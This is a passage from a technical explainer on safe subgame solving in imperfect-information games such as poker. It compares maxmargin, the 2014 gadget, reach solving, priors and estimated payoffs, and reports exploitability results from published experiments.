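Both values are calculated assuming that the opponent has reached the subgame with hand I and responds perfectly from there on. The difference M(I) is the margin, which is positive if the hand has become less valuable to the opponent. Re-solving with the 2014 gadget only ensures that no margin is negative, while maxmargin solving maximizes the smallest margin.

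The linear program needs one new variable, m, for the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, where player 2 guesses Heads with probability h and Tails with probability t, the task is to maximize m subject to

1 − 2h + m ≤ 0,
1 − 2t + m ≤ 0.5,
h + t ≤ 1.

The first line covers Heads coins, for which the blueprint's value is 0, and the second covers Tails coins, for which it is 0.5. Setting m to 0 gives the constraints of the 2014 gadget. The best solution never forfeits and makes the two margins equal, so h = 5/8 and t = 3/8. Play is then worth −1/4 to player 1 with Heads and 1/4 with Tails, in both cases 1/4 less than the blueprint's value.

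Algorithms such as CFR can handle larger subgames than a linear-programming solver, so Moravcik and colleagues also designed a gadget game for them. The opponent first chooses which hand to enter the subgame with and has no option to terminate. Chance then deals the program a hand, with probabilities that depend on the cards and on the program's own earlier play. The subgame continues as usual, except that the alternative payoff for the chosen hand is subtracted from all of the opponent's payoffs. In the 2014 version, the opponent instead receives a random hand and decides whether to follow or terminate.

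Entering with hand I therefore earns the opponent v_new(I) − v_old(I), which is −M(I). The opponent does best by choosing the hand with the smallest margin, so the program's best strategy makes that margin as large as possible. If the program kept to its blueprint, every hand would earn 0.

To measure the margins, Ha weights each hand's value by the probability that the cards and the program's earlier play allow that hand, while Brown and Sandholm use ordinary averages in chips, as in the formulas here. The two measures can favour different strategies when some hands are much more likely than others. They agree in Coin Toss because Heads and Tails are equally likely.

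### When exploitability must fall

A positive margin lowers exploitability if the opponent has a best response to the new strategy that reaches the subgame. Suppose it does so with hand I. The program's exploitability is then lower than the blueprint's by at least

π₋(I) × m,

where π₋(I) is the probability that the cards and the program's own actions would lead to the subgame with the opponent holding I. Ha proves this by working backwards through the opponent's earlier decisions, but there is also a shorter argument. An opponent could have used the same trunk strategy against the blueprint and would have earned at least m more whenever it led to the subgame with that hand. The blueprint was therefore more exploitable by at least that amount.

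In Coin Toss, a perfect opponent sells every Heads coin and plays every Tails coin against the maxmargin strategy. The coin lands Tails half the time and m is 1/4, so exploitability must fall by at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. It falls by exactly 1/8, from 1/2 to 3/8.

The condition fails if the opponent has a better option outside the subgame. For example, if a Tails coin sold for $1, player 1 would sell every coin, and no change to the Play subgame that kept playing Heads unattractive could lower player 2's exploitability. The improvement would still help player 2 if player 1 chose Play by mistake.

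### Margins in no-limit hold'em

Moravcik and colleagues tested maxmargin solving on an improved version of Nyx, a program that had come second in one of the no-limit events at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They kept Nyx's strategy for the first three betting rounds and recomputed its river strategy with three methods: unsafe solving, the 2014 gadget and maxmargin. The new river strategies used the same bet sizes as the original, with up to 16 actions per decision, but distinguished every hand instead of grouping similar ones. To save time, they left out subgames with 1,000 or more betting sequences. Ha reports results for about 2,000 subgames per method, each solved with 10,000 iterations of CFR+.

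The smallest margin averaged −518.5 mbb/h (95% confidence interval ±49.19) for unsafe solving, 8.79 (±2.45) for the 2014 gadget and 101.49 (±7.09) for maxmargin. Maxmargin came first, as expected, because it maximizes the smallest margin. The more useful finding is that the 2014 gadget achieved less than a tenth of the available margin.

Ha reads the −518.5 as a sign that unsafe solving may have made Nyx much more exploitable. But the experiment did not measure exploitability, and Coin Toss shows that margins and exploitability can be only loosely related. The table gives both margins for several of player 2's strategies.

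| Player 2's strategy | Guess Heads | Guess Tails | Margin, Heads | Margin, Tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mostly Heads | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Even guesses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe solution | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

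The unsafe solution and the equilibrium strategy have the same smallest margin, −0.5, but the unsafe solution is the most exploitable strategy in the table, while the equilibrium strategy is not exploitable. Among the safe strategies, guessing evenly is less exploitable than the maxmargin solution, even though its smallest margin is 0. A perfect opponent sells every Heads coin against any of the safe strategies, so player 2 gains nothing by lowering the value of playing one. Maxmargin lowers that value anyway, and in doing so gives up some of the possible improvement against Tails coins.

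Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in versions of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop or the turn and allow only a few bet sizes. They computed blueprints with coarser and finer groupings of hands, then re-solved every subgame without grouping hands. Maxmargin was less exploitable than the 2014 gadget in all nine comparisons. In the smaller flop game with the coarsest grouping, the blueprint was exploitable by 88.69 mbb/h, which the 2014 gadget reduced to 60.16 and maxmargin to 30.05. The relative difference was much smaller in the turn game, where the gadget reduced exploitability from 684.6 to 454.9 mbb/h and maxmargin reduced it to 427.6.

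Unsafe solving did better than both in eight of the nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. In the turn game, it lowered exploitability from 684.6 to 130.4. In the ninth comparison, which used the larger flop game and the finest grouping, it raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8. Program designers had to choose between safe methods that missed much of the possible improvement and an unsafe one that usually did better but occasionally did far worse.

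### Why equally good solutions differ

Many researchers came to regard maxmargin as the better gadget because of its results in these tests. But the developers of DeepStack found that the older gadget worked better in their early experiments. Obscuro, a program for a chess variant in which players see only part of the board, solves both gadget games and uses a rule of thumb to choose between the results. Researchers usually attributed such exceptions to inaccurate estimates of the values in the gadget game.

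Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, showed that maxmargin can do worse even when every value is exact. In their example, the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and the program then guesses or forfeits. It wins 1 for a correct guess, gets 0 for a wrong one and loses 1 for forfeiting. The equilibrium strategy is to guess each side half the time, which earns 1/2 whatever the opponent chose. The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads, so it averages 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails.

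Guessing evenly raises both of those values to 1/2, so it is a solution of the 2014 gadget. It is not a maxmargin solution, because it improves one value by 1/2 and the other by 1, while guessing heads three quarters of the time improves both by 3/4. But an opponent who always chooses tails then holds the program to 1/4, half of what the equilibrium strategy guarantees. This happens because maxmargin measures improvement from the blueprint. If the blueprint does better against one choice than another, improving both by the same amount keeps the imbalance.

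Every maxmargin solution also solves the 2014 gadget game, so the older gadget always offers at least as good a best case. Its drawback is that it offers bad solutions too. Kubíček and colleagues proved a bound that shows which solutions are better. If no margin is negative, the new strategy's exploitability is lower than the blueprint's by at least

Σ π(I) M(I),

where the sum runs over the opponent's hands and π(I) is the probability that hand I reaches the subgame when the opponent plays a best response to the new strategy. The margins that matter are those of the hands that a strong opponent would bring. For all the safe strategies in Coin Toss, this means Tails only, with a probability of 1/2. Guessing evenly has a Tails margin of 0.5 and lowers exploitability by 0.25, while maxmargin has a Tails margin of 0.25 and lowers it by 0.125.

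The gadget game loses this information because its equilibrium may leave parts of the subgame unvisited. With the 2014 gadget, this happens whenever the opponent can terminate with every hand at no loss. Maxmargin has a milder form of this problem. The opponent enters only with the hands that have the smallest margin, so the solution may make arbitrary choices in decisions that matter only against other hands. But in the real game, opponents can reach the subgame with those hands too.

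### A small chance of entering

Game theorists have long dealt with careless play in unvisited parts of a game by assuming that players make small mistakes. If every action has some tiny probability, every situation can arise, so a strategy must be sensible in all of them. Computing such refined equilibria for a whole game is often numerically unstable. Kubíček and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by assuming mistakes only in the decisions that the gadget adds at the start, because that is where the gadget game and the real game differ.

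A gadget game sequential equilibrium is an equilibrium of the gadget game reached by forcing the opponent to take each opening action with a probability of at least ε times a fixed weight, then shrinking ε towards zero. The weights are called the prior. Because the result is still an equilibrium of the gadget game, it keeps the safety guarantee for any prior.

The prior determines which safe solution the program gets. Kubíček and colleagues recommend setting it from the opponent's blueprint strategy, so that the opponent's mistaken entries into the subgame come most often with the hands the blueprint would bring there. Unsafe solving relies entirely on this information, whereas here it is used only to choose among strategies that are already safe. In their experiments, they kept every weight at 0.001 or higher so that hands the blueprint never brings would still count.

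The change to the linear program affects only the expression to maximize. To the program's guaranteed value in the gadget game, one adds ε times its value against each opponent hand, weighted by the prior. For Coin Toss, this is the same as choosing h and t to minimize player 1's winnings,

½ × max(0, 1 − 2h) + ½ × max(0.5, 1 − 2t) + ε × [0.6(1 − 2h) + 0.4(1 − 2t)],

where 0.6 and 0.4 come from the blueprint's range of 60% Heads and 40% Tails. Every safe strategy gives the same total for the first two terms, 0.25, so the last term breaks the tie. In larger games, the solver checks whether its solution would still be optimal with ε set to 0. If it would not, the solver tries again with a smaller ε.

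The last term amounts to a weighted sum of the margins. In 2016, Ha listed such a sum among the ways of combining margins that might be worth trying. The sum alone would allow some margins to be negative, but in this method the first two terms prevent that. The sum only affects the choice among solutions that are equally good in the gadget game.

CFR needs a small adjustment at the opponent's opening decisions. In each iteration, CFR picks a set of probabilities x for the available actions, such as following or terminating. The modified algorithm plays

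x′ = (1 − ε)x + εp

instead, where p contains the prior's probabilities, and applies the matching conversion to the regrets before it stores them. The rest of the subgame runs as before. An iteration takes about the same time, though the algorithm may need more of them.

The prior has less influence on maxmargin, where the opponent always enters with some hand. The mistakes are too rare to affect decisions that the program already has to make against that hand. For example, the maxmargin solution of Coin Toss is unique, so no prior can change it. In the 2014 gadget game, however, the opponent may terminate with every hand, and then the prior alone determines how the program plays.

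### What the prior does in Coin Toss

The blueprint prior gives Heads more weight, so player 2 should guess Heads as often as safety allows. Since t must be at least 1/4, the solution is h = 3/4 and t = 1/4. Player 2 no longer forfeits needlessly. If player 1 keeps to the blueprint, player 2 now wins an average of $0.10 when player 1 chooses Play, instead of losing $0.20.

Exploitability is still 0.5, the same as the blueprint's, because a perfect opponent enters the subgame only with Tails and the probability of guessing Tails is still 1/4. An even prior would also remove the forfeits, but all the safe strategies that never forfeit would then tie, and their exploitability ranges from 0.25 to 0.5. A prior that gave Tails more weight than Heads would lead to guessing Heads and Tails equally often, which is the least exploitable safe strategy.

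This agrees with a proof by Kubíček and colleagues that, for any solution of the gadget game, some refined solution gives none of the opponent's hands a higher value. Restricting the search to refined solutions therefore cannot exclude the best one. Finding the best one may require a prior that reflects how a strong opponent would reach the subgame. The blueprint may reflect this poorly, so experiments are needed to determine how well the blueprint prior works.

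### Experiments in three small games

Kubíček and colleagues used Leduc hold'em and small versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards in secret for a series of prizes. In Liar's dice, players roll their dice in secret and take turns raising a claim about what all the dice show, until someone challenges it. All three are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly.

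For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run, to imitate the imperfect strategies that real programs start from, and generated 20 more with random action probabilities. They used 5,000 iterations of CFR with ε = 0.001 to re-solve the subgames that begin after a fixed number of moves or, in Leduc, after the shared card appears. They tested each gadget with no prior, an even prior and the blueprint prior. For comparison, they ran unsafe solving and computed the best subgame strategy possible without changing the program's earlier play.

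Adding a prior to a gadget never increased exploitability and often lowered it, sometimes by more than 50%. The gains were larger with the 2014 gadget than with maxmargin. Maxmargin often did better than the 2014 gadget when neither used a prior, as earlier researchers had found, but the 2014 gadget did better in Leduc hold'em when both used one. Solving the subgames by linear programming instead of CFR gave similar results. CFR took more iterations to converge with a prior, but stopping it early produced a strategy no worse than it would have without one.

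Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor and got worse, relative to the other methods, as the blueprint improved. The 2014 gadget with the blueprint prior always did at least as well as unsafe solving, and it cannot make the program more exploitable than its blueprint. If this were also true in hold'em, program designers would no longer have to choose between safety and the large gains that Brown and Sandholm measured for unsafe solving. Kubíček and colleagues leave hold'em to future work, and performance in a game the size of Leduc is only weak evidence of how useful the blueprint's range would be there.

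A second experiment matched the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, where the programs looked only one move ahead and used a trained estimate of what would follow. Kubíček and colleagues scored each method by its worst result against any other method. In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and maxmargin did poorly with every prior. In Liar's dice the reverse was true, so maxmargin is still better than unsafe solving in some games. The 2014 gadget with the blueprint prior did well in both. These results are only a rough guide to exploitability, because none of the competing programs was designed to exploit its opponent.

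No choice of prior helps when all the safe solutions are bad. Suppose the program's blueprint always plays rock in the version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chooses first. Rock is then worth 0 to the opponent, paper 1 and scissors −1. To keep scissors at −1, the program must keep playing rock every time, so the only solution to both gadget games is the fully exploitable blueprint. But scissors earns the opponent 2 less than paper against this blueprint, so the program could let scissors become much more valuable without giving a perfect opponent any reason to choose it.

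## Using the opponent's earlier mistakes and estimated values

An opponent who picks scissors against that blueprint makes a mistake before the subgame begins, because paper would earn 2 more. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. A program that accounts for gifts can let a bad choice become more valuable to the opponent, as long as it stays bad, in order to defend better against stronger choices. In the example, player 1 gives up 1 by choosing rock, 2 by choosing scissors and nothing by choosing paper. Adding these gifts to the old values of 0, −1 and 1 makes all three alternative payoffs 1. Player 1's values for the three choices always sum to zero, so maxmargin can do no better than lower them all to 0, which requires playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. The program therefore finds the equilibrium even though the blueprint always loses to paper.

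Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper develops this idea into a method called reach solving. The paper also adds two techniques that replace the blueprint's values with estimates of the equilibrium values. Reach solving can keep the safety guarantee, while the other two lose it but had much lower exploitability in most of the paper's tests.

### Reach solving

Let v(I′) be the most that the opponent could earn from an earlier decision I′ against the blueprint, and let v(I′, a′) be the most the opponent could earn after choosing action a′ there. The gift from choosing a′ is

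g(I′, a′) = v(I′) − v(I′, a′),

which is zero if a′ is the best action. An opponent can make several mistakes on the way to a subgame, so reach solving adds up the gifts along the path and raises the hand's alternative payoff by the total. If M(I) is the ordinary margin for hand I, the reach margin is

M_r(I) = M(I) + Σ g(I′, a′),

where the sum runs over the opponent's earlier decisions and the actions that led from them to I. The change works with either gadget. The 2014 gadget now requires that no reach margin is negative, and reach-maxmargin maximizes the smallest reach margin.

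In Coin Toss, selling a Heads coin earns player 1 0.5, while playing it against the blueprint earns 0, so playing Heads is a gift of 0.5. Playing a Tails coin earns 0.5 and selling it loses 0.5, so there is no gift. The alternative payoffs therefore change from 0 and 1/2 to 1/2 and 1/2, and reach-maxmargin maximizes m subject to

1 − 2h + m ≤ 0.5,
1 − 2t + m ≤ 0.5,
h + t ≤ 1.

The solution is to guess Heads and Tails with equal probability. Player 1 then does best to sell every Heads coin for 0.5 and play every Tails coin for an average of 0, which earns 1/4 per game. Player 1 earned 3/8 against the maxmargin solution and 1/2 against the blueprint.

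Player 2 could still do better by guessing Tails three quarters of the time, as in equilibrium. The 2014 gadget with the new payoffs allows this strategy, because it now requires only that h and t are both at least 1/4. But it also allows the blueprint and the strategy of guessing Heads three quarters of the time, which are both exploitable by 0.5. Gifts enlarge the set of safe strategies but don't determine which one the solver chooses. A prior that gave Tails more weight than Heads would select the equilibrium strategy, while the blueprint prior, which gives Heads 60%, would select the one that guesses Heads three quarters of the time. Kubíček and colleagues leave combining priors with reach-maxmargin to future work.

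### Gifts that may disappear

A program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches is in effect re-solving all of them, so the opponent's other options may not keep their blueprint values. Suppose Sell leads to its own subgame, where player 2 finds a better strategy that lowers the value of selling a Heads coin from 0.5 to 0.25. The gift from playing Heads is then only 0.25, but a solver working on the Play subgame would still use the blueprint value and count a gift of 0.5.

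Relying on the blueprint's figure is still safe in the original sense. Player 1 might earn up to 0.5 by playing Heads, but could already earn that much by selling it against the blueprint. What the program loses is the stronger guarantee that re-solving a subgame must reduce exploitability whenever a best response reaches it with a hand that has a positive margin. To keep this guarantee, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift:

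⌊g(I′, a′)⌋ = max v(I′, a) − v(I′, a′),

where the maximum is over a′ itself and any actions a that end the game immediately. In poker, folding is such an action. It costs the opponent the chips already in the pot, whatever strategy the program computes later.

For example, suppose an opponent with a certain hand would lose 100 chips by folding, an average of 130 by calling, and an average of 60 by raising, if play continued against the blueprint. Calling gives up 70 chips compared with raising. But re-solving might make raising much less attractive, so the program counts only the 30 chips that folding would have saved.

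In the version of Coin Toss where a sale ends the game, the lower bound is the full 0.5. If selling led to further play, the lower bound would be 0 and reach-maxmargin would return the ordinary maxmargin solution. The lower bound is also 0 in rock-paper-scissors, since all three of player 1's choices lead into the subgame. A program using this bound would have to keep the blueprint that always plays rock, even though there is only one subgame and using the full gifts would be safe.

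With lower bounds, Brown and Sandholm prove the following theorem. Let σ′ be the program's strategy after it has re-solved every subgame with reach-maxmargin, and let σ⁻ˢ be the same strategy except that it keeps the blueprint in one subgame, S. If a best response to σ′ reaches S with hand I, then

exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ⁻ˢ) − π₋(I) M_r(I),

where exp is exploitability and the reach margin uses the lower bounds. The theorem has the same form as the one for maxmargin, with the same probability π₋(I), but the smallest margin that the solver can achieve is at least as large, so the guaranteed reduction is too. In Coin Toss, a best response reaches the subgame with Tails. Its reach margin is 1/2 and its probability is 1/2, so exploitability must fall by at least 1/4, which is exactly how much it falls.

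### Dividing a gift between subgames

A single mistake can lead to many different subgames, depending on the cards that follow. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this difficulty with a version of Coin Toss in which, after player 1 chooses Play, both players see a second coin flip that sends them to one of two identical subgames, S₁ or S₂. Player 2 then guesses as before. Under the blueprint, player 2 guesses Heads and Tails equally often in both subgames, so Play is worth 0 to player 1 with either coin. Player 1 could sell a Heads coin for 0.5, so choosing Play with one is again a gift of 0.5 to player 2.

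If player 2 re-solves only S₁, always guessing Tails there is a good choice. A Heads coin then earns player 1 an average of 0.5 (1 in S₁ and 0 in S₂), and a Tails coin earns an average of −0.5 (−1 in S₁ and 0 in S₂). Selling the coin would earn the same in each case. Player 1 averages 0 overall, the best possible result for player 2. The gadget game permits this strategy if the alternative payoff for Heads in S₁ is 1. That is an increase of twice the gift, but play reaches S₁ only half the time.

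In a real match, however, player 2 would re-solve S₂ by the same reasoning whenever play reached it. If player 2 always guesses Tails in both subgames, Play is worth $1 to player 1 with a Heads coin, twice as much as selling it. Player 1 then averages $0.25 a game, so player 2 does no better than with the blueprint. If player 2 can also forfeit, it can do worse than the blueprint. Suppose it guesses Tails half the time and forfeits otherwise. Play is then worth $1 to player 1 with a Heads coin and $0 with a Tails coin, which the gadget game permits. If player 2 does this in both subgames, it loses an average of $0.50 a game.

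A program must therefore divide each gift among the subgames that can follow it. The increases in the alternative payoffs, each weighted by the probability of reaching its subgame, must total no more than the gift. In the example, player 2 could raise the Heads payoff by 1 in S₁ and leave it unchanged in S₂, or raise it by 0.5 in both. Brown and Sandholm use the second kind of division, raising a hand's payoff by the size of the gift in every subgame it can reach. Jackson's 2014 method also accounted for how much value an opponent gives up by reaching a subgame, but Brown and Sandholm point out that the method is not correct in theory for a program that re-solves any subgame it reaches.

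Dividing the gift equally among flops wastes much of it in hold'em. There are 1,755 essentially different flops, and a gift from before the flop may be useful on only a few of them. If the program knew which ones, it could let the opponent's value rise much further there and leave it unchanged on the rest. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tested an unsplit version, which multiplies the gift by 1,755 on every flop, as if it were used on that flop alone. This version is safe only if the gifts go unused on most flops.

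### Estimated alternative payoffs

Even when the solver accounts for gifts, the alternative payoffs still depend on how the blueprint performs against a perfect opponent. If the blueprint plays badly, the opponent's values are high, and a new strategy can keep the opponent below them without being good. In Coin Toss, for example, the blueprint lets the opponent earn 0.5 in the Play subgame with a Tails coin, while an equilibrium strategy would hold the opponent to −0.5.

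Brown and Sandholm propose setting the alternative payoffs to estimates of what the opponent would earn with each hand in equilibrium. For Coin Toss, the true equilibrium values of Play are 1/2 with Heads and −1/2 with Tails. These are also the sale prices, so terminating in the gadget game pays the same as selling, and the gadget game is identical to Coin Toss. To keep both values within these limits, player 2 must guess Heads at least 1/4 of the time and Tails at least 3/4, which leaves only the equilibrium strategy.

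The drawback is that the blueprint no longer has to be among the strategies that satisfy the gadget game's limits. If an estimate is too low, there may be no such strategy, and the one that the solver chooses may be more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different kind of bound. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that agrees with the blueprint outside the subgames, and suppose that every estimate is within Δ of what the hand would earn against σ*. Maxmargin solving with these estimates then produces a strategy σ′ with

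exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ*) + 2Δ.

If the program played σ*, no hand would earn more than Δ above its estimate, so every margin would be at least −Δ. Maxmargin maximizes the smallest margin, so its margins are also at least −Δ. Each hand therefore earns at most Δ more than its estimate, and the estimate is at most Δ more than the hand would earn against σ*. At the root of each subgame, each hand therefore earns at most 2Δ more than it would against σ*. The proof extends this limit to the whole game by working back through the opponent's earlier decisions, as in the proof for the 2014 gadget.

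Suppose the estimates for Coin Toss are 0.7 and −0.7, both wrong by 0.2. The maxmargin strategy then guesses Heads 15% of the time and Tails 85%, which is exploitable by 0.1, below the bound of 0.4. If both estimates are instead too high by 0.2, at 0.7 and −0.3, the solution is still the equilibrium strategy, because maxmargin depends only on the difference between the estimates.

The bound doesn't depend on how exploitable the blueprint is inside the subgames. A program with accurate estimates can therefore find a good strategy even if its blueprint is poor, but inaccurate estimates can lead it to replace a good blueprint strategy with a worse one. Whether the method is useful depends on how easily a program can obtain accurate estimates.

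Brown and Sandholm estimate values within the blueprint's abstraction, assuming that the opponent is limited to it too. Both players then make similar errors, which partly cancel. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who always choose rock draw every game, which gives the correct equilibrium value of zero, although either would lose every game to an opponent who always chose paper. In one comparison they report, an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of the full game gave a value within 2 mbb/h of the correct one (35 against 37).

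This comparison is encouraging, but a gadget game needs a good estimate for every hand, and errors that cancel overall may not cancel for each hand. The two players who always choose rock also show this. Under their strategies, choosing paper is worth 1, but its equilibrium value is 0.

### When the estimates are uncertain

A gadget game treats its alternative payoffs as exact, and small differences between them can greatly change the solution. Brown and Sandholm describe an opponent who could enter a subgame with either of two hands, whose estimated values are 1 and 10. The program can choose a strategy that lowers these values to 0.99 and 9.99 or one that changes them to 1.01 and 0. The methods above all choose the first strategy, because the second gives the weaker hand a margin of −0.01. But the estimates are unlikely to be accurate to a hundredth, and the second strategy removes the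 stronger hand's entire estimated value.

Distributional alternative payoffs build this uncertainty into the gadget game by making the payoff for terminating a random variable centred on the estimate. At the start of the gadget game, the opponent sees the amount drawn for their hand, but the program does not. The opponent then decides whether to take that amount or enter the subgame.

Suppose the two hands are equally likely and both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table adds up what the opponent earns on average with each hand by always taking the better option.

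| Opponent's values for entering | Total with fixed payoffs | Total with uncertain payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 9.99 | 11.00 | 11.79 |
| 1.01 and 0 | 11.01 | 11.40 |

The first strategy scores 0.01 better in the program with fixed payoffs, but the second scores 0.39 better with uncertain payoffs. An opponent whose hand is worth about 10 in the subgame can avoid an unusually low payoff by entering it. This option is worth about 0.4 on average, but lowering the hand's value to 0 makes it worthless. The small increase for the other hand has much less effect.

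If the distributions are very narrow, the game is almost the same as the ordinary 2014 gadget game. If they are very wide, the program maximizes the sum of the margins, some of which may be negative.

Taken literally, the new gadget game is infinite, because the opponent needs a separate decision for every amount that could be drawn. But the amount no longer matters once the opponent has entered, so the solver only needs the overall probability of entering with each hand. Brown and Sandholm prove that the program's strategy comes out the same if, in each iteration of CFR, the opponent enters with probability

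P(X ≤ v),

where X is the random payoff and v is what entering with that hand would earn in that iteration. The solver can therefore work with a gadget game of the original size.

Brown and Sandholm got better results in practice from a variant based on Hedge, an algorithm that gives more valuable actions exponentially more weight. If the payoff drawn is x, the opponent enters with probability

e^(ηv) / (e^(ηv) + e^(ηx)),

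where η controls how strongly the choice depends on the difference between v and x. The solver averages this probability over the distribution of x.

It also needs a width for each distribution. In their tests, Brown and Sandholm set the standard deviation to the gap between a hand's blueprint value and the value it could earn with a best response in the game without abstraction, so hands that can exploit the blueprint more get wider distributions. They describe this as a heuristic that worked well. It relies on exact best responses, which are practical to compute in reduced versions of poker but not in full no-limit hold'em.

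### Which gadget to use with uncertain values

Errors in the estimates also affect the choice between gadgets. Brown and Sandholm's theorem about estimates applies to maxmargin, but in their experiments they added estimates to the 2014 gadget because maxmargin did worse with them. They think maxmargin tends to overfit to the assumed values. In its gadget game, the opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so a single estimate that is much too low can make the solver concentrate on that hand. In the 2014 gadget game, chance deals the hands, and the program has to keep playing well against every hand that enters the subgame.

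*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) describes a program that uses both gadgets, because its approximations often make it impossible to keep every margin positive. The program tries reach-maxmargin first and keeps the solution if all the margins are positive. Otherwise it uses the 2014 gadget with gifts. If every margin is negative, the opponent enters the subgame with every hand, so the program in effect treats all possible starting states as equally likely. This combination performed best in the paper's experiments.

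Obscuro, the chess program that solves both gadget games, also uses gifts. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), the program estimates them from its current strategies for both players and adds them to the alternative payoffs. These estimates are not the lower bounds that Brown and Sandholm's theorem requires.

### Exploitability in three versions of hold'em

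Brown and Sandholm tested these techniques in the same reduced versions of no-limit hold'em they used to compare maxmargin with the 2014 gadget. These are two flop games, the larger of which allows more bets, and a turn game. Storing a complete strategy without grouping hands takes 1.1 GB for the small flop game, 4 GB for the large one and 35 GB for the turn game, which is small enough to compute a strategy's exact exploitability.

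The blueprints distinguish every hand before the last betting round. In the flop games, each betting sequence on the flop has 1,286,792 information sets, which the blueprints sort into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. In the turn game, each betting sequence on the turn has 55,190,538 information sets, which the blueprints sort into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 groups. The program re-solves the last round as soon as its cards are dealt, without grouping hands. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h. "Combined" means the 2014 gadget with both gifts and estimated, distributional payoffs.

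| Game and number of groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | 2014 gadget | Maxmargin | Reach-maxmargin | Combined, split gifts | Combined, unsplit gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop, 200 | 886.9 | 146.8 | 601.6 | 300.5 | 298.8 | 102.1 | 95.60 |
| Small flop, 2,000 | 373.7 | 39.58 | 177.9 | 139.9 | 139.0 | 57.98 | 49.24 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 91.28 | 5.514 | 54.07 | 43.43 | 41.47 | 22.58 | 17.33 |
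| Large flop, 200 | 283.7 | 65.59 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 134.0 | 49.33 | 49.13 |
| Large flop, 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.22 | 101.7 | 77.89 | 72.22 | 38.52 | 37.22 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 41.41 | 396.8 | 23.11 | 19.50 | 18.80 | 9.840 | 8.777 |
| Turn, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 424.4 | 116.8 | 113.3 |
| Turn, 2,000 | 465.1 | 85.95 | 321.5 | 299.6 | 298.3 | 85.80 | 83.24 |
| Turn, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.34 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 233.5 | 72.59 | 70.68 |

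The table above multiplies all of the small flop game's figures from the longer version of the paper by ten. The longer version prints 88.69, 60.16 and 30.05 for the first blueprint, the 2014 gadget and maxmargin, and seems to use an older unit for that game alone. In the conference version, Brown and Sandholm report only the finest groupings, and they give 91.28 for the blueprint that the longer version lists at 9.128.

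Adding split gifts to maxmargin lowered exploitability in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.4% to 7%. Unsplit gifts lowered it more in every comparison. In the turn game with 20,000 groups, exploitability was 234.4 mbb/h with maxmargin alone, 233.5 with split gifts and 175.5 with unsplit gifts. The largest relative gain over maxmargin was in the small flop game with the finest grouping, where unsplit gifts lowered exploitability by 40%, from 43.43 to 25.88.

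These results suggest that gifts go unused in most subgames, but a program cannot rely on this. In another test in flop hold'em, Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts in reach-maxmargin by a range of factors. A factor of 0 gives ordinary maxmargin, and a factor of 1 gives the version with a guarantee. Exploitability was lowest at a factor of about 1,000, but at 100,000 it was higher than at 0.

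The estimated values account for most of the improvement in the last two columns. In the turn game with 200 groups, replacing the blueprint's values with estimates in the 2014 gadget lowered exploitability from 454.9 to 120.6 mbb/h. Making the payoffs distributional lowered it to 119.4. Adding gifts lowered it to 116.8 when they were split and 113.3 when they were not.

Estimates alone did worse than the safe methods in one comparison, the large flop game with 30,000 groups. They left an exploitability of 30.09, against 23.11 for the ordinary 2014 gadget and 19.50 for maxmargin. Adding distributional payoffs reduced it to 10.54, which suggests that a few inaccurate estimates had too much influence on the solution. In the small flop game with the same number of groups, however, distributional payoffs raised exploitability from 24.23 to 34.30, and adding gifts then lowered it to 22.58.

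Even with split gifts, the strictly safe methods did worse than unsafe solving in the eight comparisons where unsafe solving had beaten ordinary maxmargin. A strictly safe method is constrained by the values of a poor blueprint, even for hands where an equilibrium strategy would let the opponent earn more. Unsafe solving doesn't have this constraint, and its assumption about the opponent's range did little harm in these eight cases.

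In the ninth case, the large flop game with the finest grouping, unsafe solving raised exploitability to almost ten times the blueprint's 41.41 mbb/h. The combined method with split gifts lowered it to 9.84 from the same blueprint. Brown and Sandholm do not explain the failure, and treat it as an example of how variable unsafe solving is. Kubíček and colleagues found that unsafe solving gets worse, relative to other methods, as the blueprint improves. That would fit this game but not the small flop game, where unsafe solving achieved its best result, 5.514 mbb/h, with the finest blueprint. The two games have the same cards and number of groups and differ only in the bets they allow, so a designer could hardly have predicted in which one unsafe solving would fail.

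The combined method comes close to offering the benefits of both approaches. It was less exploitable than unsafe solving in six of the nine comparisons with split gifts and in seven with unsplit gifts. With split gifts, it removed 75% to 88% of the blueprint's exploitability and never made a blueprint worse, though the method does not guarantee this. Unsafe solving was clearly better only in the small flop game with 2,000 and 30,000 groups.

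The evidence comes from three closely related games in which opponents could bet only the amounts for which the blueprint already had a reply. In full no-limit hold'em, an opponent can bet any amount up to a whole stack, and most of these bets lead to situations for which the blueprint has no strategy or value.

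## Nested solving and bets outside the blueprint

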